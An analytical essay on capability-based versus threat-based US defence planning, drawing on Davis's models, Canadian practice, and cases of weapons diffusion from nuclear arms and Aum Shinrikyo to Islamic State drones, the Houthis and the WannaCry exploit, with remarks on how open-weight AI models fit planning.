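V is the invader's speed in kilometres per day, T is the number of days before its air defences stop protecting it, and Z is the number of armoured vehicles defenders must destroy to stop it. N is the number of aircraft available, or their equivalent in missiles, and k is the number of vehicles each destroys per day. Davis's illustrative goal was to stop the army within 100 kilometres, roughly the depth of Kuwait. Suppose the army covers 35 kilometres a day, has one day of protection and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. If 100 aircraft destroy four vehicles each per day, the army stops after three and a half days and about 120 kilometres. Davis also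 assumed that a dozen more aircraft would arrive each day, which brings the distance close to 100 kilometres. But if the army moves twice as fast, has five days of protection and can lose 3,000 vehicles, it goes more than 600 kilometres, even with the reinforcements.

No country's name appears in the formula. Iraq's army is one set of values among many, and the planner learns under which conditions the defence fails. Davis thought that detailed scenarios often hid such conditions. A single scenario tested some capabilities severely but made optimistic assumptions about others, so it was not the worst case that people assumed the Pentagon planned for. For example, a very large invasion force takes longer to assemble, which gives the defender more warning.

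The last step is to choose a portfolio, a mix of purchases that fits the budget. The planner scores each option for its value in different types of conflict and its effects on the health of the forces and on allies and potential enemies, then compares the weighted average of these scores with the cost. Davis made up the figures below to illustrate the idea. The existing force scores 5.

| Option | Score out of 10 | Extra cost ($ billion) | Score per $ billion |
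|---|---|---|---|
| Package of small bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 |
| Permanent joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Smaller surveillance and communications package | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Larger surveillance and communications package | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 |

The bombs and the fighters have the same score, but the bombs cost a twelfth as much. The ranking depends on weights chosen by judgement, so Davis recommended looking for purchases that did well under many weightings.

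This method kept the adversary categories but gave them a different role. Davis compared a Soviet-style peer, rogue states and terrorists on nine scales, including the size of their forces, the warning they would give and their incentive to use weapons of mass destruction. The peer was the hardest opponent on size, but terrorists were harder on almost every other scale. A planner using separate scales instead of a single label can change one value, such as a militia's weapons, without changing the rest.

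### Canada's early start

Canada formally adopted capability-based planning in June 2000, fifteen months before Rumsfeld's report. Moody's staff-college thesis, *Issues & Recommendations for Instituting Capability-Based Planning in the Canadian Forces* (2005), traced the decision to the end of the Cold War. Canada had planned against Soviet-style forces, but by 2000 its defence department could identify no major direct military threat to the country and foresaw none, so a method that did not need a named enemy suited it. Canada also expected many smaller operations that differed in their details, and it had a shrinking budget and ageing equipment.

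By 2006 the Canadian Forces had a written procedure for planning this way. Staff took scenarios approved by the country's top military officer, worked out how they would carry out each mission, and checked for missed tasks with a war game. They then rated each task by how often it arose and how much the mission depended on it. They turned the important tasks into goals for the whole force and compared these with the existing forces, noting surpluses as well as gaps. The procedure let them trace each gap back to a government policy.

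It took Canada most of a decade to get this far. In 2005 it had assessment teams for only two of five planned areas, which Moody blamed on a lack of permanent staff and officers' loyalty to their own services. The Chief of the Defence Staff ordered the department that year to make the method a permanent part of its planning, and analysts needed about three more years to complete a first full version, according to Defence R&D Canada's *Canadian Government Strategic Capability Roadmap* (2009). By 2017, according to Hébert's *Capability Based Planning, Is It Still Viable?*, planners were using ten generic scenarios in a three-year cycle to look five to thirty years ahead.

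### Knowing how much is enough

Critics of capabilities-based planning doubt that it can show when to stop buying. One critic quoted in CSIS's *Bad Idea* (2017) wanted threat-based planning back because it offered "clear and identifiable benchmarks". Johnson (2022), in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I*, argued that the benchmark disappears when planners must be able to beat the best technology anyone might have in twenty years, because no weapon is ever good enough. They credit an imaginary enemy with their own ideas for future weapons, and then need something better still. Without a particular enemy and place to plan for, he wrote, the only possible answers are "longer range" and "more weapons".

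The method does provide a benchmark for a single mission, since a planner can use the 100-kilometre goal to judge whether 100 aircraft are enough. But Davis took that distance from the depth of Kuwait, so the standard still depended on a real place. The criticism is stronger for the force as a whole, because Davis admitted that there was no rigorous way to trade one mission against another and relied on practical judgement. The Pentagon, for instance, thought it enough to be able to drop one brigade by parachute, because it could hardly imagine needing to drop a division and a larger capability would be expensive. Planners also cannot simply rank wars by likelihood, since some are unlikely because the United States is prepared for them. Many weapons also serve several missions, so the cost of an armed drone that watches a border one week and strikes a target the next cannot be assigned to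 a single mission.

The older, threat-based method's benchmark was less firm than it looked. Aspin's staff could say exactly how many divisions two wars required, but they reached that number partly by working back from a budget. The main loss from abandoning the method may have been political. According to *Threat-based defence planning*, a report for the Canadian military by Borzillo, Dumas and colleagues, Aspin had resisted moving away from named threats because he thought he needed them to persuade Congress and the public. General James Mattis, who later returned to named rivals as defence secretary in 2018, suggested that the Pentagon had perhaps also lost public support by abandoning the threat-based approach.

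### Strategy and procurement

Colonel Michael Pietrucha of the U.S. Air Force was harsher in a 2015 essay for USNI News, the U.S. Naval Institute's news service, arguing that the Pentagon had stopped making strategy and started collecting weapons. His example of good planning was AirLand Battle, the doctrine the U.S. Army unveiled in 1981 for fighting the Soviet army in central Europe. The Army knew the terrain and the Soviets' doctrine and supply system, and it bought equipment and trained troops to match. After 2001, he wrote, planners were looking into a "fog bank" at an enemy with no geography, culture or objectives.

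Pietrucha also objected to labels such as "rogue state" and "near-peer". He thought that only China, Russia, North Korea and Iran needed serious attention as state adversaries, and that planners should study each individually. Davis also wanted to replace the categories, but with a set of measurements instead of individual countries.

Pietrucha's account of how procurement displaced strategy is plausible, but his evidence is mixed. He listed adversaries that the United States had failed to deter since 2001, including al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea. The list does not show that the planning method caused these failures, since the United States had also failed to deter Iraq from invading Kuwait in 1990, when its planners were still concentrating on a named enemy. His main example of a poor purchase, a short-range stealth fighter for the long distances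 of the Pacific, resembles the F-22. But the Air Force had planned to buy that aircraft in the threat-based review of 1993, and an extra squadron of it did badly on Davis's illustrative scorecard. The 2001 review also took geography into account. The Department of Defense ordered more aircraft carrier patrols in the western Pacific and told the Air Force to plan more emergency bases there and in the Indian Ocean.

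Johnson was less critical of the method than Pietrucha. He thought it was unavoidable after the Cold War, when the United States had no strong enemy, and credited it with producing useful research. But he objected that the Pentagon kept using it after China and Russia had become obvious threats. He also thought it encouraged planners to expect an enemy to give up once it lost its weapons, so they bought small numbers of expensive precision weapons for short wars and neglected the large stocks of cheap ammunition that a long war consumes. The war in Ukraine, where both sides kept fighting despite heavy losses, supports him. Davis's formula has the same weakness, because it reduces the enemy's determination to the number of vehicles it can lose before it stops.

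### The wars already under way

Robert Gates, who became defence secretary in 2006, turned planning back toward immediate dangers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), he wanted forces for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries", and the Pentagon became reluctant to pay for weapons without a current or near-current use. He planned to add about 20,000 soldiers, while the Air Force gave less priority to fighters and more to drones and propeller-driven aircraft. Many supporters of the ground forces thought Rumsfeld's method had neglected the troops in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of high-technology weapons for distant wars. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, compared it to buying flood insurance while one's house was on fire.

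The method had covered these missions. Davis's 2002 list included attacks on terrorists in Afghanistan and an invasion to change a rogue state's government, and the 2001 rule provided for occupying a defeated country. But the rule provided for only one such occupation, and by 2003 the United States was occupying Iraq while still fighting in Afghanistan. The planners had anticipated the right types of war but underestimated how many would happen at once and how long they would last. A long list of possible wars makes that mistake easier, because officials can point to a war on the list without budgeting much for it.

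The magazine defended Rumsfeld's idea by listing surprises from the years of threat-based planning. In 1989 nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defence secretary, and about seventeen months later Iraq invaded Kuwait. Cheney could win the war because earlier officials had left him weapons, such as the F-117 stealth fighter, that worked against an enemy they had not foreseen. This is a good argument for flexible weapons. But the list also included the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban, both of which came after the Pentagon had adopted the new method. Neither method was much good at predicting wars, and the magazine recommended a mixture of the two.

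The Pentagon still considered more than two scenarios after Gates returned to naming countries. The 2010 review considered about eleven, according to Borzillo and colleagues, including a war with China over Taiwan, the collapse of North Korea's government, and cyber attacks on the United States. Planners had also considered many scenarios before Rumsfeld's changes. The 1997 review examined 45, including aggression by an unnamed great power.

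### Were they ever alternatives?

CSIS concluded in 2017 that the choice between threat-based and capabilities-based planning was largely a false one. Every list of needed capabilities assumes that someone might do something dangerous, so capabilities-based planning also requires an assessment of threats. The two methods differ in how many threats planners examine. Davis had made the same point fifteen years earlier, calling the contrast with threat-based planning a "red herring". He opposed relying on one or two scenarios with fixed enemies, dates and warning times. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise criticized the single scenarios more than the use of threats. CSIS thought the confusion, made worse by the 2001 review's poor description, had ruined the term "capabilities-based planning" for good.

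CSIS was right about the logic but underestimated how much the range of threats matters. It wrote that nobody still advocated assessing only two specific threats. If reports about the Pentagon's March 2025 guidance are accurate, planners have since narrowed further to a single scenario, a Chinese seizure of Taiwan. A planner with one scenario will buy different things from a planner with fifteen, even if both assess threats carefully.

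Most American allies fall somewhere in between. Borzillo and colleagues compared seven countries' plans published up to about the start of 2021. They found that Australia, France, Italy, Norway and Britain still based their planning on capabilities, though most were paying more attention to particular states. Sweden planned mainly against Russia, and Israel against Iran and nearby armed groups. Much of this pattern is explained by which neighbours a country has. Italy, which faced the least specific threat, had the most general plan. Hébert recommended that Canada combine the methods, planning a broad, flexible force around capabilities and choosing specialised equipment for named threats. He noted that Canada's recent contributions to allied operations had often been specialised anyway, such as refuelling aircraft in flight and training foreign troops.

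CSIS suggested a more useful question, which is how to divide money between gaps that planners already know about and dangers that a wider set of scenarios might reveal. The answer depends on what planners are certain of. They know who the attacker would be in an invasion of Taiwan, but with an open-weight AI model, they may be more certain of the weapon than of who would use it.

### Knowing the tool but not its user

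Rumsfeld's planners had to guess what weapons would exist in twenty years, whereas a planner worried about an open-weight model can download it. Defenders can test copies of their own networks with the same model an attacker would use and see which weaknesses it finds. They can often start before the open-weight model is released, because a closed model with similar abilities usually appears some months earlier. Planning around an existing tool and a period of months removes much of the guesswork that the 2001 review acknowledged and Johnson criticised.

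The list of possible users has become longer and harder to check. Intelligence agencies can watch missile tests and count the countries that have missiles, but nobody can count the private copies of an open-weight model. Capabilities-based planning assumes that the method of attack is easier to predict than the attacker. Open-weight models therefore fit that assumption better than the missiles and stealth aircraft of 2001 did.

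Testing published models can help planners prepare for attacks within almost anyone's reach, but they still need to study particular states to prepare for the strongest attacks. Attackers may be able to do more with a model than tests show, because they can train it further, connect it to other software or add their own expertise. They still have to obtain the drone, get into the network or organise the operation, and groups differ greatly in their ability to do so. The most capable states may also use models that they never publish.

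### Drones and software flaws

Small drones are a good case for planning without a named enemy. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from hobby drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and both armies in Ukraine have used similar aircraft in enormous numbers. Whether a soldier, a smuggler or a terrorist is flying the drone, a defender has to detect it with radar, cameras, microphones or radio receivers, decide whether it is hostile, and then jam its signals, shoot it down or catch it.

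AI changes the defence against drones in the same way whoever launches them. Many small drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, so jamming the link often defeats them. If onboard software can recognise a target and steer towards it, the drone no longer needs the link during the final approach, and the defender needs guns, nets or interceptor drones to stop it. A planner who knows what the software can do can foresee this without knowing who will use it. Under Davis's approach, the planner would set a goal, such as stopping ten drones that arrive within one minute without radio links, and then compare the cost of different ways to meet it.

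The attacker's identity matters more for how many interceptors a site needs than for which type. A gang might send three drones at a prison, while Russia has launched several hundred long-range attack drones at Ukraine in one night. An airbase near a hostile state therefore needs far more interceptors than an airport threatened mainly by criminals, even if both buy the same type.

Software repair depends even less on who attacks. In March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. In May, North Korean hackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. In June, Russia's military intelligence service used it in NotPetya, a destructive attack that began in Ukraine and damaged companies around the world. The same fix closed the flaw to both attackers, although in the Pentagon's terms North Korea was a rogue state and Russia a near-peer.

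How long a system is exposed depends on how quickly its operator installs fixes and how quickly attackers learn to exploit the flaws. Suppose a port operator takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers take 20 days to work out, from the published fix, how to exploit the flaw. The port is exposed for 10 days. If a downloadable model cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the port is exposed for 28 days. To get back to 10 days, the operator must install fixes within 12 days. It can set that goal, and budget for the staff and testing equipment, without knowing who the attackers are.

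Patching has its own limits. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines, so it could spread to computers that already had the fix. A determined intelligence service may use a flaw unknown to the software's maker, or recruit an employee. Defending against such a service requires knowing what it wants and how it works, which is one reason to grade attackers by skill.

### An island chain

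The island chain from southern Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines is much harder to plan for without naming the enemy. Only China could plausibly attack it on a large scale. A generic description of the threat, such as a large state with many missiles and an amphibious fleet, would still identify China but would omit the geography.

Geography determines much of what the defenders should buy. Pietrucha pointed out that a short-range stealth fighter could be very useful in Europe, which has many hardened airfields close together. He thought the only workable base for such aircraft against China was Okinawa, which Chinese missiles could destroy. He preferred bombers, which can carry more and fly from farther away.

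Johnson gave a similar example with missiles. A ground-launched missile with a range of a thousand miles could hit Moscow from NATO territory, and Russia would probably see it as a strategic threat and assume that it could carry a nuclear warhead. The same missile fired from Guam, the American island in the western Pacific, would fall into the sea before reaching China. A generic requirement for a longer-range missile may therefore produce a weapon that is too provocative for Europe and too short-ranged for the Pacific. If planners studied each adversary and place, they might find that they need two types of missile, and how many of each.

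Davis's halting mission also has to change for Taiwan. His goal was to stop an army within 100 kilometres of desert, but Taiwan's defenders want to stop the invaders before they land, and the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The number of targets becomes the number of ships China can send. The delay depends on Chinese air defences, and the number of aircraft depends on which bases survive Chinese missiles and whether Japan and the Philippines allow their use. The formula still works, but each value now comes from studying one country and its neighbours.

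An open-weight model might change some of these values by helping Chinese forces find targets or the defenders find ships, but the adversary and the place would stay the same.

Both kinds of planning apply to the ports that would load American reinforcements for a Pacific war. The Pentagon can set a single software repair standard for all of them without a war scenario. But if it can afford to bring only some ports up to that standard this year, it needs a scenario to choose which ones.

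## What happened to the categories when earlier weapons spread

Dangerous technology spread from one type of adversary to another long before anyone could download an AI model, with very different results. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons and no armed group does. Islamic State, however, turned hobby drones into bombers within months. Political scientists have offered four main explanations for such differences. Each leads to different expectations about AI, and each can be checked against past cases.

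### Four explanations

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a weapon's spread depends on adoption capacity, the money and organisational ability needed to turn a technology into military power. Equipment costs more when it has no civilian market. The organisational ability needed depends on how much an armed force must change its recruitment, training and doctrine to use the weapon well. A state that lacks the money looks for a substitute, such as an alliance with a country that has the weapon. A state may also buy the equipment but get little from it because it cannot reorganise its forces.

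Horowitz also predicted who gains from a new weapon, based on its price and how much organisational change it requires. He expected expensive weapons that fit easily into existing forces to favour countries that are already rich, and cheap weapons that require new habits to favour young organisations, which have fewer old habits to unlearn. He tested the second prediction on suicide bombing, using a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility. Critics writing for H-Diplo, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy, objected that age did not fit the management research behind the theory, and proposed using a group's size instead. As their objection shows, outsiders can estimate what a weapon costs, but they can hardly measure an organisation's flexibility before seeing whether it succeeds.

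Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, made the narrower claim that the most advanced weapons had become so complex that copying them no longer saved time or money. Many scholars had assumed that a rising state could catch up cheaply by copying the leader. Imperial Germany needed about three years to match Britain's *Dreadnought*, the first of a new type of battleship, whereas China was still struggling to build jet fighters as good as America's. The Gillis added in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that much of the know-how is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it by practice and never write it down, so spies cannot steal it.

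Stephen Biddle, of Columbia University, studied how armed groups fight with the weapons they have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonstate Warfare*, a guide to his 2021 book of the same name, describes a continuum on which some groups already fight more conventionally than many states. Most analysts expect states to fight with massed armour and armed groups to hide among civilians. Biddle thought a group's position on the continuum depended less on its equipment than on how much it had at stake and how its internal politics worked. His example of strong institutions was Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement, whose elected council appointed the leader and oversaw military operations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he found that decisions there rested mostly on the authority of an office rather than on personality.

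Audrey Kurth Cronin, then at American University, was more worried about the weapons themselves. *Power to the people* (Cronin, 2020) contrasts closed technologies such as nuclear weapons, which states control tightly, with open ones such as dynamite and the AK-47 rifle, which almost anyone can get. Small groups take up tools that are cheap, portable, easy to use and useful for many purposes. States also gain from new technology, but she argued that small groups were gaining relatively more.

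In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the historian Randall Law called Cronin's work the best widely available on terrorism and technology. The political scientist Deborah Avant objected that Cronin treated states mainly as sources of order and so overlooked how new technology helps governments do harm. Avant also noted that the features that make a tool useful to terrorists make it useful to everyone else, which makes it hard to regulate.

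The theories overlap, but they differ on one important kind of adversary, a badly run group with a good, cheap weapon. Cronin's argument suggests that such a group will be dangerous, while Biddle's suggests that it will waste the weapon.

### Nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might have to face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

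Horowitz's theory explains much of this record. The cost kept most countries from building a bomb, and West Germany and Japan, which could have afforded one, relied on American protection instead. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also restrained countries, and money does not explain why Pakistan and North Korea succeeded while many richer states never tried. The Pakistani and North Korean governments wanted the bomb badly enough to keep engineers working on it for decades.

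Libya shows how little a government may gain by purchase alone. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took Dutch uranium enrichment designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya reportedly paid his network about $100 million for equipment and also received documents on weapon design. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, much of the equipment was still in crates. The Gillis would expect this, since Libya had bought the machines but lacked experienced people to run them.

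American planners classified countries by their relations with Washington, as O'Sullivan had complained, rather than by whether they had the bomb. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and a missile able to reach the United States in 2017, yet in 2018 the Pentagon still called it a "rogue regime" alongside Iran, which had no bomb. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, lifted most of the sanctions in 2001 when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and agreed in 2008 to civilian nuclear trade with India.

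The spread of nuclear weapons changed US military plans. The United States began installing missile interceptors in Alaska in 2004, largely because of North Korea, and any war on the Korean peninsula now carries a nuclear risk that Aspin's planners could treat as hypothetical. None of the new nuclear states has used the weapon in war. Each gained a permanent ability to threaten its use, which so far only governments with territory and a lasting military organisation have been able to maintain.

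### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had more money and more scientists than almost any terrorist group before it. Estimates of its wealth run from several hundred million dollars to $1 billion. It had around 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and it recruited science and medical graduates from leading universities. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and set out to arm the sect for it. By outside estimates, its chemical weapons programme cost about $30 million.

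In June 1994 members of the sect released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020, and sending thousands to hospital. Two days later police raided the sect's buildings, and they soon arrested its leaders. In 2018 Japan executed Asahara and twelve others. The sect's attempt to develop biological weapons took years and killed nobody.

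The sect got little for its money because of how Asahara ran it. He promoted people for their devotion, set deadlines his staff could not meet, and kept changing priorities. His scientists were mostly young and had little industrial experience, and secrecy kept them from asking outsiders for help. Their large factory never worked as intended. Leaders prepared the Tokyo attack in about two days because they expected a police raid, so it was far smaller than the war they had planned.

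Horowitz's measure of flexibility has difficulty explaining Aum's failures, because the sect was only about a decade old and should have adapted easily. Biddle's explanation fits better. Authority in Hezbollah belonged to an office, but in Aum it belonged to Asahara personally, and nobody could tell him that a plan was failing. Aum also lacked tacit knowledge, because the graduates Asahara recruited could not learn how to run a factory from published science. Better technical advice would have solved only some of these problems.

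One group's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. Aum's attacks might have been much worse if the group had been better managed. It operated for years before the police moved against it, partly because Japanese authorities were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. A US Senate inquiry found that American agencies had not considered the sect dangerous before the Tokyo attack.

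No state sponsored the weapons programme, so Aum is a clearer test of what a private group can do than most other cases. Planners did not create a category for it. In 1996 Congress paid to train local emergency services to respond to such weapons, which would be useful no matter who used them next. The State Department listed Aum as a foreign terrorist organisation in 1997 and kept it on the list until 2022, more than two decades after it had lost any ability to repeat the attack. By 2002 President Bush was warning that rogue states might give such weapons to terrorists, which was not how Aum had acquired them.

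### Islamic State's drones

Islamic State ran a bombing campaign with far cheaper weapons. Larter (2017) reports in *SOCOM commander* that the group bought ordinary four-rotor drones for about $2,000 each and fitted them to fire a small munition. In October 2016, explosives hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers. Rassler (2018) found in *The Islamic State and Drones* that by the spring of 2017, when Iraqi forces were fighting to retake Mosul, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria.

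General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, described a day when 70 drones flew, twelve of them overhead at one point, and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped. American aircraft controlled the sky above the drones, but soldiers could only shoot at them with small arms. He called this a "momentary advantage" that his forces had to correct.

The bombs killed few people. Military officials put the total at more than a dozen, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten wounded patients a day. The drones did more damage by making other weapons more effective. Operators filmed streets from above, guided suicide drivers by radio, and corrected the aim of mortars and rockets. CTC Sentinel (2017), a journal published at the West Point military academy, concluded that the group had defended the inner city confidently,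 combining car bombs and drones inventively, but that its opponents had fought better.

Cronin's account explains why the group could start. Shops around the world sold the drones, and a clever schoolchild could make the modifications. It explains less well how the group kept going. Rassler traced purchases from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers ordered parts for the group through front companies in Britain and Spain, often paying by PayPal. In December 2015 an American strike killed one of the brothers, Siful Haque Sujan, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested associates within days. The drone campaign peaked more than a year later, so the group probably had other suppliers.

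Islamic State also held territory, including cities with factories. Its officials ran weapons production through a central authority that set technical standards and required regular output figures. Drone pilots filled in forms before and after each flight. Losing a hundred drones a month would have cost about $200,000, a small sum for a group that taxed millions of people, but its workshops, trained pilots and smuggling routes were harder to replace.

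The campaign collapsed within a few months. An Iraqi officer quoted in Rudaw's *Iraqi army says it has put ISIS drones out of service* said that sorties against one unit fell from 72 on the first day to 52 on the second, then to eight once jamming began, and finally to none. Jamming could not have ended the whole campaign, because in June a fighter near Raqqa, in Syria, still reported 15 or 16 attacks a day. By September, American-backed forces in both countries had reported only seven drones in the month. *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (Hennigan, 2017) reported that officials credited American air strikes for the decline. By then the group had also lost Mosul and most of Raqqa, and with them much of the organisation that supported the drones.

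Planners treated the drones as a weapon problem. In July 2016 the Pentagon wanted roughly $20 million to begin work on defences (The Washington Times, 2016). By September 2017 it had a $700 million programme under two senior Army generals (Anchorage Daily News, *Pentagon tests technology to fight ISIS drones*, 2017). At the price Thomas quoted, that would have bought 350,000 drones. The Pentagon gave the job to the agency it had created to deal with roadside bombs. One of the agency's scientists pointed out that manufacturers kept making drones easier to fly, while no comparable market existed for defences (Defense One, *The Pentagon’s IED-Hunters Have a New Target*, 2017).

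This was a sensible use of planning by capability. The Pentagon's view of Islamic State itself hardly changed. In its January 2018 strategy, the Pentagon still classed the group as a terrorist organisation, although it had recently run cities, factories and a small air force.

### The Houthis and the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen, have kept up a campaign for much longer. They seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014, took over much of the national army's arsenal and have governed most of the north since. In November 2023, after the war in Gaza began, they started attacking merchant ships. By January 2025 they had attacked more than 100 with missiles and drones, sunk two and killed four sailors. They sank two more in July 2025. Many shipping companies rerouted their vessels around Africa, which adds roughly ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe.

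The United States responded with forces it had bought to fight much stronger enemies. Its warships fired interceptor missiles that cost up to several million dollars each, some at drones that cost thousands. In April 2024 the Navy secretary, Carlos Del Toro, told senators that the Navy had fired nearly $1 billion in munitions to counter Houthi and Iranian attacks. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Yemen between March and May 2025, before Oman arranged a truce.

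Minor (2026) reports in *A Fresh Look at the Houthi Threat to Maritime Shipping* that the strikes of 2024 and 2025 hurt the Houthis but did not end their ability to attack. When she wrote in July 2026, they had not attacked a commercial ship since the previous year, but traffic had not recovered because the threat was enough to keep ships away.

The lull ended that month. On 20 July the Houthis announced a blockade of Saudi shipping, and three days later they said they had hit two Saudi tankers. Saudi officials confirmed that one had caught fire, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Claim Attack on Saudi Tankers in Red Sea* (2026). Five tankers had already changed course to avoid the strait of Bab al-Mandab, at the southern end of the Red Sea. In August an attack there killed four crew on a cargo ship. Yemen's government blamed the Houthis, who had not claimed responsibility when MarineLink's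 *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) appeared.

In September the Houthis took the coast beside the Bab al-Mandab Strait in about seven days. Al-Qadhi noted that a force backed by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed about 16 days in 2017 just to reach Mokha, the coast's main port (*The Seven-Day Lightning Offensive That Changed Yemen's War*, 2026). Xinhua reported that the Houthis claimed 5,400 square kilometres and landed unopposed on an island in the middle of the strait (*Houthis seize Yemen's entire western coast after taking Bab al-Mandab Strait area*, 2026). Lister reported that they also fired missiles and drones at Saudi energy sites and targeted the capital, Riyadh (*As US steers clear of Yemen fight, the Iran-backed Houthis launch*, 2026). By late November they were about 60 kilometres from Aden, the Yemeni government's temporary seat, according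 to The Jerusalem Post (*Houthi advance toward Aden threatens Saudi Arabia, global shipping*).

Missiles and drones explain only part of this advance. The Houthis opened the main phase by firing at the headquarters of the opposing commander, Tareq Saleh, but he escaped, and his forces later withdrew without a long battle. Al-Qadhi reported that the withdrawal had been decided in advance. Reuters' *Houthi blitz leaves Saudi Arabia exposed, Iran emboldened* (2026) blamed Saudi intelligence failures and the collapse of Saudi Arabia's Yemeni allies. The Houthis had been recruiting for nearly two years, and their opponents estimated that the group had mobilised more than 76,000 fighters. This is close to Biddle's description of a group with a large stake in the war and institutions able to raise an army.

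The missiles themselves are more a case of state sponsorship than of diffusion. Ballistic missiles that can hit ships are not sold commercially. In January 2024 American commandos seized Iranian-made missile parts from a boat bound for Yemen, one of many such shipments. Al-Qadhi wrote that one purpose of the September offensive was to remove Saleh's forces because they had been intercepting arms smugglers, which suggests that the Houthis still needed imports about eleven years after they first fired ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia. The Gillis' theory explains this need, since the Houthis could not simply copy the most advanced weapons and a state had to supply parts and expertise.

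Iran's help does not explain when the Houthis fight. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, other groups backed by Iran attacked targets in the region, but the Houthis left shipping alone until July. Minor thought this was partly because they hoped to gain from private talks with Saudi Arabia. Some analysts saw the July blockade as an Iranian move to gain leverage, and Al-Qadhi reported that Iranian advisers helped plan the September offensive. But the Houthis also have their own aims. On 30 November they offered Saudi Arabia a seven-point ceasefire that covered ports, airports and oil exports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*. Iran could cut off the missiles but might not be able to order the Houthis to stop.

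The United States changed its legal label for the Houthis four times in about four years. The outgoing Trump administration listed them as a foreign terrorist organisation in January 2021, and the new Biden administration removed them a month later, although Houthi weapons had hardly changed. The United States then put them on a different terrorist list in January 2024 and restored the first designation in March 2025.

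Washington treated the Houthis as a non-state group throughout, although they ruled a capital city and by 2026 had declared a blockade. Under Aspin's method, such a group would be a lesser included case, requiring no dedicated US forces. The Navy did handle the Houthis in that it lost no warship to them, but it used up interceptors that it would also need in a war with China, and it could not make merchant captains feel safe.

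### The exploit behind WannaCry

Software can spread more widely than missiles because copying it costs nothing. America's National Security Agency (NSA) had developed a program, called an exploit, that broke into computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and on 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. Any government or criminal gang with an internet connection could download it that day, and the NSA could not take it back.

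North Korean hackers put it into WannaCry, which began spreading on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run public hospitals and other health services, and the health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address he had found in the program's code. Registering the address cost about $11 and worked as an off switch.

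Others used the same code with different results. Before WannaCry appeared, criminals had begun using it to mine cryptocurrency on infected computers, and many victims did not notice. Russia used it in the NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated caused $10 billion of damage. The Russian hackers had first broken into the company behind a popular Ukrainian accounting program and sent out their malware as an update. The leaked code was one part of an operation for which they already had the people and the access.

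The leak fits the Gillis' argument poorly, because one of the world's most advanced intelligence agencies built the exploit and others could use it within weeks. Unlike with a jet fighter, the necessary know-how was already in the file, so someone who copied it did not have to understand how the NSA had found the flaw. The exploit was an open technology in Cronin's sense from the day of the leak, but its two most destructive users were governments, which supports Avant's objection.

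North Korea's hackers were already capable before the leak. In February 2016 they stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, more than 500 times what they made from WannaCry. They could keep attacking because a government paid, trained and protected them. The leaked exploit helped them carry out one large attack, but its effect faded as people installed the fix.

American officials publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, seven months after the attack, and prosecutors charged one of its programmers in 2018. The Pentagon kept calling North Korea a rogue regime and had no reason to change the label, because neither the country's aims nor its army had changed.

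This is the closest of the five cases to the release of an open-weight model, which also puts the results of expert work into a file that anyone can copy. One fix closed the Windows flaw, but a model is more general and can help its user look for the next flaw after defenders have closed the first.

### One attack or a long campaign

A group can keep up a campaign only if it can replace what it loses. Islamic State could replace its drones as long as it held its workshops. The Houthis have a government's revenue, mountains to hide launchers in and a supplier in Iran, so a thousand American strikes did not stop them. Aum could not replace its leaders after police arrested them. North Korea could replace an exploit because it had a standing force of hackers, which a small gang would lack.

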